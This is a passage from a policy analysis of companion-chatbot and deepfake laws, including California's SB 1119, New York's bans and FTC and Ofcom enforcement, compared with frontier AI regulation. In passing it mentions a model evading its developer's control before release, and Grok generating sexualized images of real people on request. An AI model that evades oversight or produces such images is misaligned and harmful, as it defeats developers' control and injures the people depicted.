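That successor was SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

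*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but regulates the product much more closely. Operators must either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal that operating systems and app stores supply under another California law, or give every user the main protections meant for children. An operator that excludes minors avoids most of the other duties but must publish how it checks ages.

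Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, the operator must assess the risks to them, document how it evaluated each type of harm, and take reasonable steps to mitigate the risks it finds. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also publish a "child safety policy" describing how it prevents and responds to these harms.

By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some allowances for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings.

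The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of output. The list repeats much of AB 1064's, including encouragement of self-harm and sexually explicit conversation. It adds items such as simulated romantic interest, claims to be conscious, excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Because the standard is now "reasonable measures", one bad reply wouldn't necessarily break the law. This brings SB 1119 close to a duty of care, with specific obligations added.

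Legislators softened the bill before passing it. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) would have required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of any covered harm. Under the final law, operators must act only on a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and can either alert the parent or connect the child to a crisis line. Legislators also replaced yearly audits with audits every two years, starting in 2029, and exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032. They also dropped punitive damages.

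Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and their parents can sue for actual harm, but only over specific failures, such as a missing crisis protocol or inadequate measures against harmful output. They cannot sue over a poor risk assessment or a skipped audit.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors. The repeal appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement rules do, so California may require less protection for children during that gap than it did in 2026.

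### New York's second law and other states

On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that New York prohibits certain features outright, whereas most states require reasonable measures against emotionally manipulative replies.

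The text that legislators passed of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets out a broad list of prohibitions. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, present anything as its personal opinion or imply that it has a professional relationship with them. It also may not use information about the minor's health or personal life from an earlier session. A tutoring chatbot that used information about a student's dyslexia from the previous week's session would seem to violate this. The attorney general can add to the list by regulation and seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

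*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares SB 243 with the laws Oregon and Washington passed in March 2026. The table below adds SB 1119 and New York's two laws.

| Law | What brings a chatbot within the law | Distinctive requirement | Who can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 2025 | It remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue | Reminders for all users | Attorney general |
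| California SB 243 | It can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Injured users |
| California SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | Time limits, risk assessments and audits | Prosecutors, children and parents |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Much the same as New York, 2025 | Further intervention if suicidal statements continue after a referral | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 | It gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship | Hourly reminders for minors, and a protocol that covers eating disorders | Injured users and the state, under consumer protection law |
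| New York, 2026 | It gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language | Twelve banned features | Attorney general |

Connecticut and Rhode Island require crisis protocols to also cover users who express an intention to harm others or threaten imminent violence, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). This rule is closer to the concerns of frontier regulation, because detecting a user who is threatening a shooting takes some of the same monitoring as detecting one who is planning a biological attack.

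### One model with many uses

Legislators have to decide whether a general assistant is a companion chatbot, and every definition so far has covered too much or too little. A 15-year-old might ask the same assistant to help with algebra and fix a game's code, then tell it that nobody at school likes her.

The chatbot probably counts as a companion chatbot all day under a capability-based definition like California's or Washington's. Gluck warns that such definitions may capture tutors and assistants even if companionship isn't their main purpose. The time the girl spent on algebra and coding would then count toward SB 1119's two-hour limit, and she might have used it up before midnight, when she most needed a referral to someone who could help.

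A definition based on behavior leaves gaps. Oregon's covers only systems that ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, so a company might escape the law by training its chatbot not to ask them, even though the chatbot would still answer a suicidal user. New York's 2025 law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general assistant could claim that exemption. Adam Raine, whose case gave SB 1119 its name, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a law that exempted homework helpers might have missed his case.

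AB 1064 borrowed New York's 2025 definition, and the legislature's analysis concluded that it covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate relationships, including the version of ChatGPT that Raine used. The trade groups agreed that it covered general-purpose models but considered this a serious defect.

New York's 2026 law mostly solves the problem by covering nearly every chatbot. It exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant doesn't qualify. As a result, rules written for romantic companion chatbots also apply to tutoring ones. It might be better to apply each duty only to the conversations it concerns. Any chatbot could be required to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, while limits on romance and memory would apply only when someone used it as a companion. The operator would still have to recognize when that was happening.

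Frontier laws largely avoid this difficulty because they define a model by the computation used to train it, regardless of how people use it. Drafters of frontier laws can therefore learn little from the companion laws' definitions. But those definitions still matter because they are broad enough to make some frontier developers answerable to state officials for how their models behave.

### Two messages to the same model

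Imagine that a large developer offers one assistant in California in late 2027 and is subject to both SB 1119 and SB 53, the state's frontier law. A 15-year-old user writes that he plans to kill himself that night. The law requires roughly the following:

1. The developer should already know from the age signal that he is a child, or be treating every user as one.
2. Its crisis protocol must produce a timely and clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline. To do this, the developer needs some way to detect the message.
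3. It must have taken reasonable measures to stop the model from encouraging him or discouraging him from telling an adult.
4. If it determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must alert his parent through a linked account or give him a direct connection to a crisis line. It cannot alert the parent if doing so risks serious harm to him, and it must tell him if it does.
5. If it alerts a parent, or learns that he has died or seriously hurt himself because of the conversations, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years.

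Later, an auditor will check whether the developer has policies for all this and follows them, and his family can sue if a violation harmed him.

The same night, another user asks for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. SB 53 doesn't specify how the model must answer, but it holds the developer to its own safety framework. If the developer promises in that framework to run a system that blocks such requests, it must do so, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if it doesn't. A refused request is not a critical safety incident under the statute, and an answered one probably isn't either unless someone gets hurt, because most of the incident categories require actual harm. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the user to anyone. California law thus leaves the response to the would-be attacker largely to the developer, though it prescribes the response to the suicidal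 boy in some detail.

Developers could still use many of the same tools and procedures to handle the two messages. They often detect both kinds with classifiers, which are models that score text for a particular risk. Both also require searchable logs, rules about who reviews a flagged conversation and when to escalate it, and a public document describing these arrangements. A company that has built these systems for self-harm can add biology more cheaply than one starting from nothing. However, the largest developers had both kinds of safeguards before SB 1119 passed, so for them the law mainly makes existing practice compulsory and open to outside checks.

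The reviewers would need different skills. A crisis reviewer has to decide quickly whether a child is in danger, usually from what the child openly says. Someone reviewing biology requests has to tell a graduate student from an attacker, who may hide his purpose and split the request among several accounts.

Other parts of frontier safety have no counterpart in SB 1119. Testers can evaluate how a chatbot handles self-harm by checking whether it says the wrong thing, but evaluating a dangerous capability requires estimating whether the model would let people do something they otherwise couldn't. That may take specialists and trials comparing people with and without the model. Securing model weights is also essential to preventing weapons misuse, because a thief can run the model without any classifier or logging. It matters little to child safety, since a teenager gains almost nothing from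 a stolen model when so many chatbots are freely available.

SB 53 also applies to a model earlier than SB 1119 does. SB 1119 covers chatbots that a company offers to users and exempts those it provides only to its own staff. SB 53 requires reports on internal use because a model that evades its developer's control could do harm before any customer uses it. A regulator who enforced only companion laws would have no reason to ask about internal use.

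SB 1119, the child safety law, is now stricter in some respects than SB 53, the frontier law. It requires companies to mitigate the risks they find and pay for outside audits, and it lets injured families sue. SB 53 has no equivalent provisions. A legislator who wanted to strengthen SB 53 could copy much of SB 1119's audit section, because its rules on document access and trade secrets are not specific to children. SB 1119 also accepts an audit done under another law if the audit's scope is substantially similar, so one auditor might eventually check compliance with both laws. However, Illinois had already required outside audits in its frontier law, so the idea did not have to come from child safety legislation.

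### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, a policy writer who previously worked on AI in the Trump White House, accepts part of the case for these laws. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, he supports a simple statute requiring large AI companies to detect or verify users' ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls, but he objects to going much further.

One of Ball's arguments is that lawsuits already push companies to protect children. The cost and bad publicity of the suicide cases led OpenAI to adopt age detection, parental controls and content limits without a statute requiring them. This is a good reason not to assume that companies would do nothing without new laws. But lawsuits generally begin after someone has been hurt, and a settlement may leave other companies unsure what the law requires. Ball concedes that some firms may ignore the threat of being sued,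 and he supports a legal baseline for that reason.

Ball also expects the First Amendment to limit these laws severely, because a rule about what a model may tell people is a rule about speech. This objection is much stronger against New York's ban on offering opinions to minors, which restricts ordinary conversation, than against requirements for crisis-line referrals or default time limits. Those requirements don't restrict the model's opinions, although a company could still challenge them. Ball notes that speech rights are weaker where lives or national security are at stake, so a rule against helping people build weapons may be easier to defend than a rule against flattery.

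Third, he argues that strict laws will drive minors to unregulated models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a website outside the United States can offer one without age checks or parental controls. In Ball's example, parents stop ChatGPT from doing their child's homework, and the child switches to a foreign service that does it but collects the child's data and has fewer safeguards.

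Pornography laws provide evidence for this effect. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes research finding that when Louisiana and other states required age checks, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Noncompliant sites also gained many British visitors after the UK began enforcing its rules.

But people who visit pornographic sites are looking for what the law restricts. A child who confides in a homework assistant may not have been looking for a companion, and a crisis referral gives her little reason to leave. Time limits and parental monitoring are more likely to drive children away. SB 1119 has both kinds of provision, so it could fail some children in the way Ball predicts and still protect others.

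Open models are a bigger problem for frontier regulation than for companion chatbot laws. A law that protects nine out of ten children achieves most of its purpose, but a safeguard against bioweapons may achieve little if the few people who want to build one can use another model. Restrictions on chatbot conversations can't solve this. Developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights, which is closer to what frontier laws address.

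Ball also complains that child safety advocates have ignored coding agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer as well as talk. He worries that broad laws will accidentally cover coding products for businesses, and thinks a California ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed and later abandoned would have done so. He asks whether children should have unsupervised access to agents that might soon be able to break into a school's network. SB 1119's fourteen categories all concern what a chatbot says or depicts, and none would clearly stop it from carrying out such an attack at a child's request.

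## What regulators learn from enforcing deepfake and child-safety laws

Even if nothing in a deepfake or chatbot law applies to frontier models, enforcing it might train officials who could later regulate them. The legislature would give an agency a new duty, along with money and staff. The agency would gain the power to demand information from technology companies, or find a new use for a power it already had. Its staff would bring cases, learn how the companies work, and develop routines for taking complaints, testing products and checking companies' claims. The legislature could then assign enforcement of a frontier law to people who had already done similar work.

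Any of these steps can fail. The legislature may add a duty without funding it, the cases may involve companies that are nothing like frontier developers, or the frontier law may go to a different agency.

### The FTC's new duty and shrinking budget

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule. Four days before President Trump signed the Act in May 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a House committee in written testimony (FTC, 2025) that the Act would "significantly expand" the agency's enforcement authority. CyberScoop (2025) reported that he also described the new technology, staff and infrastructure that enforcing it would require.

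The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed cutting consumer-protection posts from 583 to 551 and their funding from $213.2 million to $194.6 million. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 posts for the whole agency, matching the total the agency had requested. The FTC (2026) then requested $426.7 million and 1,183 posts for 2027, roughly its 2025 level. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and antitrust hiring. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may therefore have used some of the agency's capacity without adding any.

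The FTC began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. Its first steps were to send reminders to at least 15 large companies, open a website for complaints, and send warning letters to a dozen companies a day after the rule took effect, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The website, which the FTC (2026) announced as enforcement began, takes complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or give people no way to submit them.

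The FTC sent the warning letters to companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told the companies that they appeared to lack a process for victims to request removal, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC's template says the letter is not a formal finding that the company broke the law. In September the agency was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that missed the deadline.

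Nudify companies are odd targets for a law about hosting. One could meet the removal duty by adding a request form and honoring requests, while continuing to make fake nudes. FTC staff who pursue such a company will learn the statute's limits, but they don't need to examine how anyone trained or tested a model. Orrick also points out that nobody yet knows what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies of an image. The agency will probably settle that question by studying image-matching software, which has little to do with frontier safety.

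Prosecutors, rather than regulators, gain experience from enforcing the Act's criminal provisions. Federal prosecutors in New York have announced two arrests. James Strahler was sentenced to 15 years in a separate case, which *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes as the first sentencing under the Act. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum is two or three years per offense, so much of the sentence presumably reflects other crimes.

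The FTC's chatbot inquiry was much closer to frontier oversight. In September 2025 it sent separate orders to Alphabet, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies tested chatbots for harm before and after release, how they approved characters and how they made money from engagement. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also develop frontier models, so officials could learn from the answers how such a company documents its tests and who inside it can delay a launch.

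But the FTC didn't need a chatbot law to ask. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which since 1914 has let it demand written reports from companies, even those it doesn't suspect of any violation. It could probably use the same power to ask about other safety testing. The method is slow, though. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

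### State attorneys general

State attorneys general are the officials most likely to apply what they learn from narrow laws to frontier regulation, because some of them enforce both. New York's attorney general enforces the state's two chatbot laws and will enforce the RAISE Act. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can also pursue chatbot companies under general consumer-protection law.

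Enforcing SB 53 resembles enforcing chatbot safety laws in one important respect. SB 53 holds developers to their own safety frameworks, so the state has to compare what a company published with what it did. A lawyer who has subpoenaed a chatbot company's records and shown that it ignored its published crisis protocol has already made this kind of comparison, and would know which documents to ask for and which engineers to question.

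Regulators have had little time to learn from the chatbot laws, most of which take effect in 2027, but attorneys general could already learn the same things in other ways. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over children's safety in 2023 under the state's general law against unfair practices. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies in a joint letter that they would hold them accountable for harming children, though many of them had no companion chatbot law to enforce.

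### Ofcom and the Grok case

The UK has come closer to the capacity argument's ideal. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, started preparing for online safety regulation in 2020, three years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. By July 2023 it had recruited 346 staff for the work and still needed more than 100 others, according to *New online safety regime will cost £169m, Ofcom says* (Owen, 2023). Both that source and the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) report Ofcom's estimate that the new regime would cost it £169 million in total up to spring 2025.

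Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) shows its online safety budget rising from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £72.6 million in 2025/26. *Internet* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives a higher projected figure of £92 million for 2025/26 and a total of £281.3 million since 2020. By either figure, Ofcom's online safety budget grew quickly while the FTC's consumer-protection budget shrank.

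Ofcom's funding has paid for skills that a frontier regulator would want. Ofcom has a behavioral team that runs randomized trials and a technology team that evaluates defenses against deepfakes. It also has the power to watch remotely while a company's algorithms are tested. Ofcom's *Making life safer online* describes a new data and intelligence team that combines the regulator's research with information from companies, charities and the police. In 2025/26, its first year of enforcement, Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services and imposed 18 fines.

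Most of those investigations concerned age checks on pornography sites. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million, but only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, reports these figures in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, and explains that many of the companies are overseas and some have arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Ofcom is learning how to find the owners of obscure foreign websites. That would help against an anonymous group that distributed a dangerous model, but not with OpenAI or Google, which are already easy to find.

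The Grok investigation is a better test because it involves a frontier developer's model. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, for sexual images of real people, including children, and sharing the results. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and sent legally binding requests for information the following week. X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making such images.

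Ofcom then reached the limit of its powers. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had already described how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots, and in February Ofcom (2026) explained what this meant for Grok. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images people shared there, but it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

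The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, opened its own investigation into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images. A general privacy law therefore let British officials examine how the model was made, which the online safety law did not.

By October 14, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its staff found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that investigators had found that Grok still produced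 sexualized images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

Ofcom's other AI investigation from January concerned age checks at Novi, which offers a companion chatbot, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. Neither case requires Ofcom to judge whether a model can do something dangerous.

Enforcement did lead to broader law, though. *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the new legislation came after Ofcom admitted it lacked power over Grok's image tool. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law at the end of April 2026, lets the government bring more generative AI services under the Online Safety Act. It also requires intimate images to be removed within 48 hours, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*. In September, Ofcom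 (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

This is an example of a narrow law growing because its regulator found a gap and said so publicly. It expanded toward more chatbots and more kinds of content, while the government's frontier bill remained delayed. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment that would let authorized testers check whether AI models could generate child sexual abuse images, testing that would otherwise be illegal. This proposal came closer to frontier practice because it involves testing a model's capabilities before anyone gets hurt.

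### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has moved from deepfakes to chatbots with less trouble over its powers. In September 2025 it won a A$343,500 penalty in federal court against a man who had posted deepfake pornography of Australian women. The next month it sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, requiring them to explain how they protected children. Companies that don't answer can be fined up to A$825,000 a day.

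The notices resemble the FTC's orders, but eSafety can connect the answers to rules it enforces. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material. An official who requests a company's test results in October and enforces a rule on the same subject in March is likely to learn more than one who only writes a study.

Australia created a separate body for risks from advanced AI, even though eSafety had spent a decade regulating technology companies. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute within its industry department.

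### China's sequence of rules

China offers the clearest example of officials using one narrow rule to build the next. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued three sets of rules in less than two years:

| Rules | In force | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Systems that choose what users see |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video |
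| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Chatbots and similar services offered to the public |

The recommendation rules created an algorithm registry. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people had to file information about its algorithm with the regulator, including a security self-assessment. The deep synthesis rules extended the registry to deepfake services, and the generative AI rules extended it to chatbots. By the third set of rules, officials had a filing system and companies had staff who knew how to use it, so the regulator could concentrate on what information to ask for.

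In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that the narrow rules gave officials experience and reusable tools that could support a broader national AI law. The registry became more demanding, and companies now generally have to pass a review before launching a public chatbot. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

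The same regulator's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and in December it published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The draft would require a person to take over when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, and would require providers to file with the existing algorithm registry.

China's experience is good evidence that a regulator can reuse what it builds, but weaker evidence about frontier regulation. The reviews have mostly concerned what a chatbot says. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and calls for companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions, mostly on subjects such as subversion, discrimination and illegal business practices. A company's model could answer all of them correctly, and the company still wouldn't know whether the model can help an amateur make a virus. The broad law Sheehan anticipated has also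 not followed smoothly. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan did not.

China's approach is also hard to copy. Its regulator can issue rules without a new legislative vote each time, and it has had a steady reason to do so because the Communist Party wants to control online information. That motive might have produced all three sets of rules even if officials had learned nothing from the first. An American state legislature has to find a new majority for each law and can assign each one to a different agency.

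### Who received the frontier duties

If enforcing narrow laws prepared agencies for frontier regulation, one might expect legislatures to give frontier duties to those agencies. They mostly haven't.

| Place | Deepfake or child-safety enforcement | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Public prosecutors and private lawsuits | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
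| New York | Attorney General | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal government | FTC and Justice Department | No general statute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement |
| UK | Ofcom | No general statute; AI Security Institute tests models by agreement |
| Australia | eSafety Commissioner | No general statute; AI Safety Institute |
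| European Union | National regulators, and the European Commission for the largest platforms | AI Office within the Commission |

California's choice of its Office of Emergency Services is the most striking, because that office mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Legislators seem to have viewed a serious AI incident as an emergency, which no agency's experience with chatbots or deepfakes would have suggested.

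New York's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to maintain cybersecurity programs and report certain attacks within 72 hours. The department's staff already know how to read a company's description of its own security and how to handle an urgent incident report. That experience may well help them enforce a frontier law, but it comes from regulating cybersecurity at financial companies rather than from enforcing deepfake or child-safety laws.

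The federal staff who know how to test frontier models work for the Commerce Department. CSIS reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. The revised FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also put an office in Commerce instead of giving the work to the FTC.

The UK's timeline fits the capacity argument especially poorly. The government set up a task force on frontier models in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November, a week after the Online Safety Act became law and before Ofcom had enforced any of the Act's duties. The institute hired researchers from AI companies and universities, and companies voluntarily gave it access to their models. The UK therefore built much of its expertise on catastrophic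 risk without a frontier law and without waiting for experience with narrow harms.

Some expertise has since moved the other way, from testing frontier models to work on specific harms. When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes including AI-made child sexual abuse images. People who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities can apply the same methods to image generators.

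The EU is a partial exception to this separation. Its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, sits in the same European Commission department as the staff who enforce the Digital Services Act against large platforms. Those staff opened their own investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, and they can tell their colleagues in the AI Office how xAI responds to questions. Even so, the EU set out the AI Office's duties in a separate, broad AI law and recruited technical specialists to carry them out.

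Narrow laws may still have contributed to frontier regulation, because officials change jobs, agencies publish their methods, and legislators can borrow a good enforcement power from another statute. But the simple version of the argument, in which an agency gains experience enforcing deepfake laws and is then put in charge of frontier regulation, describes China better than it describes any American state or the UK.

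### Which skills would carry over

Demanding documents is probably the most useful skill these agencies practice. Companies delay, send incomplete answers or claim that everything is a trade secret, and officials have to learn to write requests that leave little room for this. Ofcom fined one pornography company £50,000 and another £30,000 for failing to answer its requests. A frontier regulator would need the same persistence with companies that have better lawyers.

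Experience in checking companies' claims is also partly transferable to frontier regulation. Ofcom found gaps in X's age checks by analyzing evidence of how they worked in practice. An official could similarly examine a developer's biological safeguards by asking for failed tests as well as successful ones. But judging a biological safeguard takes specialists, whereas anyone who sees pornography on an unverified account can tell that the age check has failed. Cyber evaluations require realistic computer networks and people who know how to attack them, and regulators get no practice in running such evaluations from the FTC's removal cases or Ofcom's age-check cases.

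Some online safety skills may not carry over to chatbots. Tech Policy Press explains that many American age-check laws apply when about a third of a site's material is pornographic, but a chatbot has no library of material to count. Officials have to test what it generates. Moving from classifying stored content to testing a system's behavior is a useful step toward frontier regulation, so regulators should learn more from enforcing a chatbot law than from enforcing a deepfake removal law.

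Experience handling incidents under these laws is only partly relevant to frontier regulation. The FTC's complaint website may bring in large numbers of reports from individual victims, which its staff will have to sort and search for patterns. SB 53 will produce a small number of technical reports, mostly from developers. In both cases, staff need to recognize urgent reports, protect the evidence and know whom to call that night.

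The most valuable lesson so far, for legislators as much as regulators, may be that regulators need powers they can use quickly. Griffiths asked Parliament to consider letting Ofcom impose temporary requirements on a company in urgent cases, because its strongest measures depend on a court. He also suggested lowering the threshold for emergency court orders, so that Ofcom would need grounds to suspect a violation and a risk of serious harm, instead of having to show that a violation was likely. A regulator facing a dangerous model would need similar powers, and would need them before release if the developer planned to publish the weights, because an order to the developer cannot recover copies that others have already made.

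## Whether narrow action lowers public demand for broader rules

Courts and regulators matter once a legislature has acted. Much of the worry about narrow laws concerns an earlier stage, when voters are still pressing legislators to do something about AI. A law on sexual deepfakes or companion chatbots might release enough of that pressure that a frontier law never passes. This pressure-valve effect requires all of the following:

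1. Voters want action on AI in general, so a law against one harm goes some way toward meeting their demand for laws against others.
2. Voters hear about the narrow law and think it is real progress.
3. They then press less hard for anything further.
4. Legislators notice and give frontier bills a lower priority.

Researchers can use surveys and experiments to study the earlier steps, which concern public opinion. They can find out whether the last step happens only by looking at what legislatures have done.

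A narrow law can greatly reduce support for broader rules among people who hear about it but have only a small effect across the electorate. Suppose a chatbot law lowers support for a frontier law by 15 percentage points among people who know about it, but only one voter in five does. Overall support then falls by 3 points. In a typical experiment, everyone in the relevant group reads about the narrow law, so the result is comparable to the 15-point drop among informed voters.

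### Reassurance, boredom and feedback

*The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), by the political scientist Murray Edelman, gives the classic account of symbolic legislation, laws that mainly show that something was done. Edelman noticed that large, unorganized groups of Americans had demanded laws to restrain big business, such as antitrust statutes, then mostly lost interest once the laws passed, even where little changed. Organized industries kept paying attention and often got the laws administered in ways that suited them. Edelman argued that the public wanted reassurance that somebody was dealing with the threat, and that passing a law provided it.

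The TAKE IT DOWN Act and California's SB 1119 are not empty in this sense. But even a chatbot law that reduces the harms it targets could have the effect Edelman described, if it falsely reassures voters that the state has "dealt with AI" and so weakens their demand for rules on catastrophic risk.

The economist Anthony Downs thought public attention would fade with or without a law. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), he described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, enthusiastically expects a quick solution, learns what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest as people get discouraged or bored and another issue arrives. If Downs is right, a drop in public concern after a chatbot law passes may have nothing to do with the law. Timing would also matter, because a legislature that uses a period of high attention to pass a narrow law may not get another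 such period soon. However, Downs also thought that agencies and programs created at the peak of the cycle tend to survive it, so a narrow law would at least leave something in place after attention fades.

Demand might also fall because people have already got some of the regulation they wanted. Christopher Wlezien's "The Public as Thermostat" (1995) found that Americans' support for more defense spending dropped after spending rose. Spending had moved closer to the level they wanted, which needn't have changed. Someone who wanted a moderate amount of AI regulation, and got some, could reasonably ask for less new regulation afterward. They would be mistaken only if they believed that a chatbot law also protected them from an engineered pandemic.

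The rival idea, policy feedback, is that a law can create a constituency that didn't exist when it passed. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and the best-known example is Social Security. Andrea Louise Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the program gave older Americans more income, more free time and a strong reason to watch Congress. They became unusually active voters who fought off cuts.

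SB 1119 could do a little of this. It will give auditors a source of income, give families a right to sue, and leave parents' groups with a victory and a list of supporters. Once a company has to assess the risks of a chatbot for 14-year-olds, a voter might also wonder why a model that can attack a power grid should face weaker rules. But the law's benefits are harder to see than a monthly Social Security payment, because a parent whose child never came to harm has no way of knowing that the law helped. The new constituency may also want stronger child safety laws and have no interest in frontier ones.

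*Beyond Safetyism*, a conservative article in American Affairs, makes a related case for starting with narrow harms. It argues that voters struggle to focus on threats unlike anything in their own lives, and that many conservatives associate warnings of existential risk with climate activism and the pandemic. In its view, dealing first with measurable harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, would build the experience and "political categories" that people will need for larger and vaguer ones. This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence that people who support limits on children's chatbots go on to support other limits on AI.

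### Leicht on salience and blame

Leicht fears losing the momentum behind child safety because he sees children's deaths as the most visible cases of a wider problem, in which companies build very persuasive machines and give them growing influence over everyone's decisions. If a law prevented those deaths, that influence would remain, but fewer people would talk about it.

Leicht argues that a narrow law could weaken demand for broader rules even if it fails. After a legislature requires age checks or parental controls, a developer can respond to any new tragedy by claiming that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school misused it. So even if the law's visible failure made voters angrier, they might blame those people instead of the developer. Leicht adds that products made for children can make parents less watchful, and says that YouTube Kids, for example, has often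 shown children unsettling videos.

The more a law relies on parental controls, the more blame it shifts from companies to parents. SB 1119 shifts some, because a parent can loosen the default time limits and the company could later point to that decision. But the company must still take reasonable measures against harmful output, whatever the parent does. Developers can also blame users or parents without a narrow law. OpenAI blamed misuse by Adam Raine in a lawsuit that his parents brought before California had any chatbot law.

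Some experimental evidence supports the claim about blame. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, proposes that individual and systemic solutions compete for limited attention. In its five experiments, people who had read about ways to change individual behavior held individuals more responsible for a problem than people who had read about systemic measures did, and they rated systemic measures as less effective. This held for climate, personal finance and health. *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) argues more broadly that behavioral scientists have focused too much on individuals' choices and too little on the rules people live under. The concern about focusing on individuals fits a parental-control law well, but not a ban on certain chatbot outputs, because a ban changes the rules for companies.

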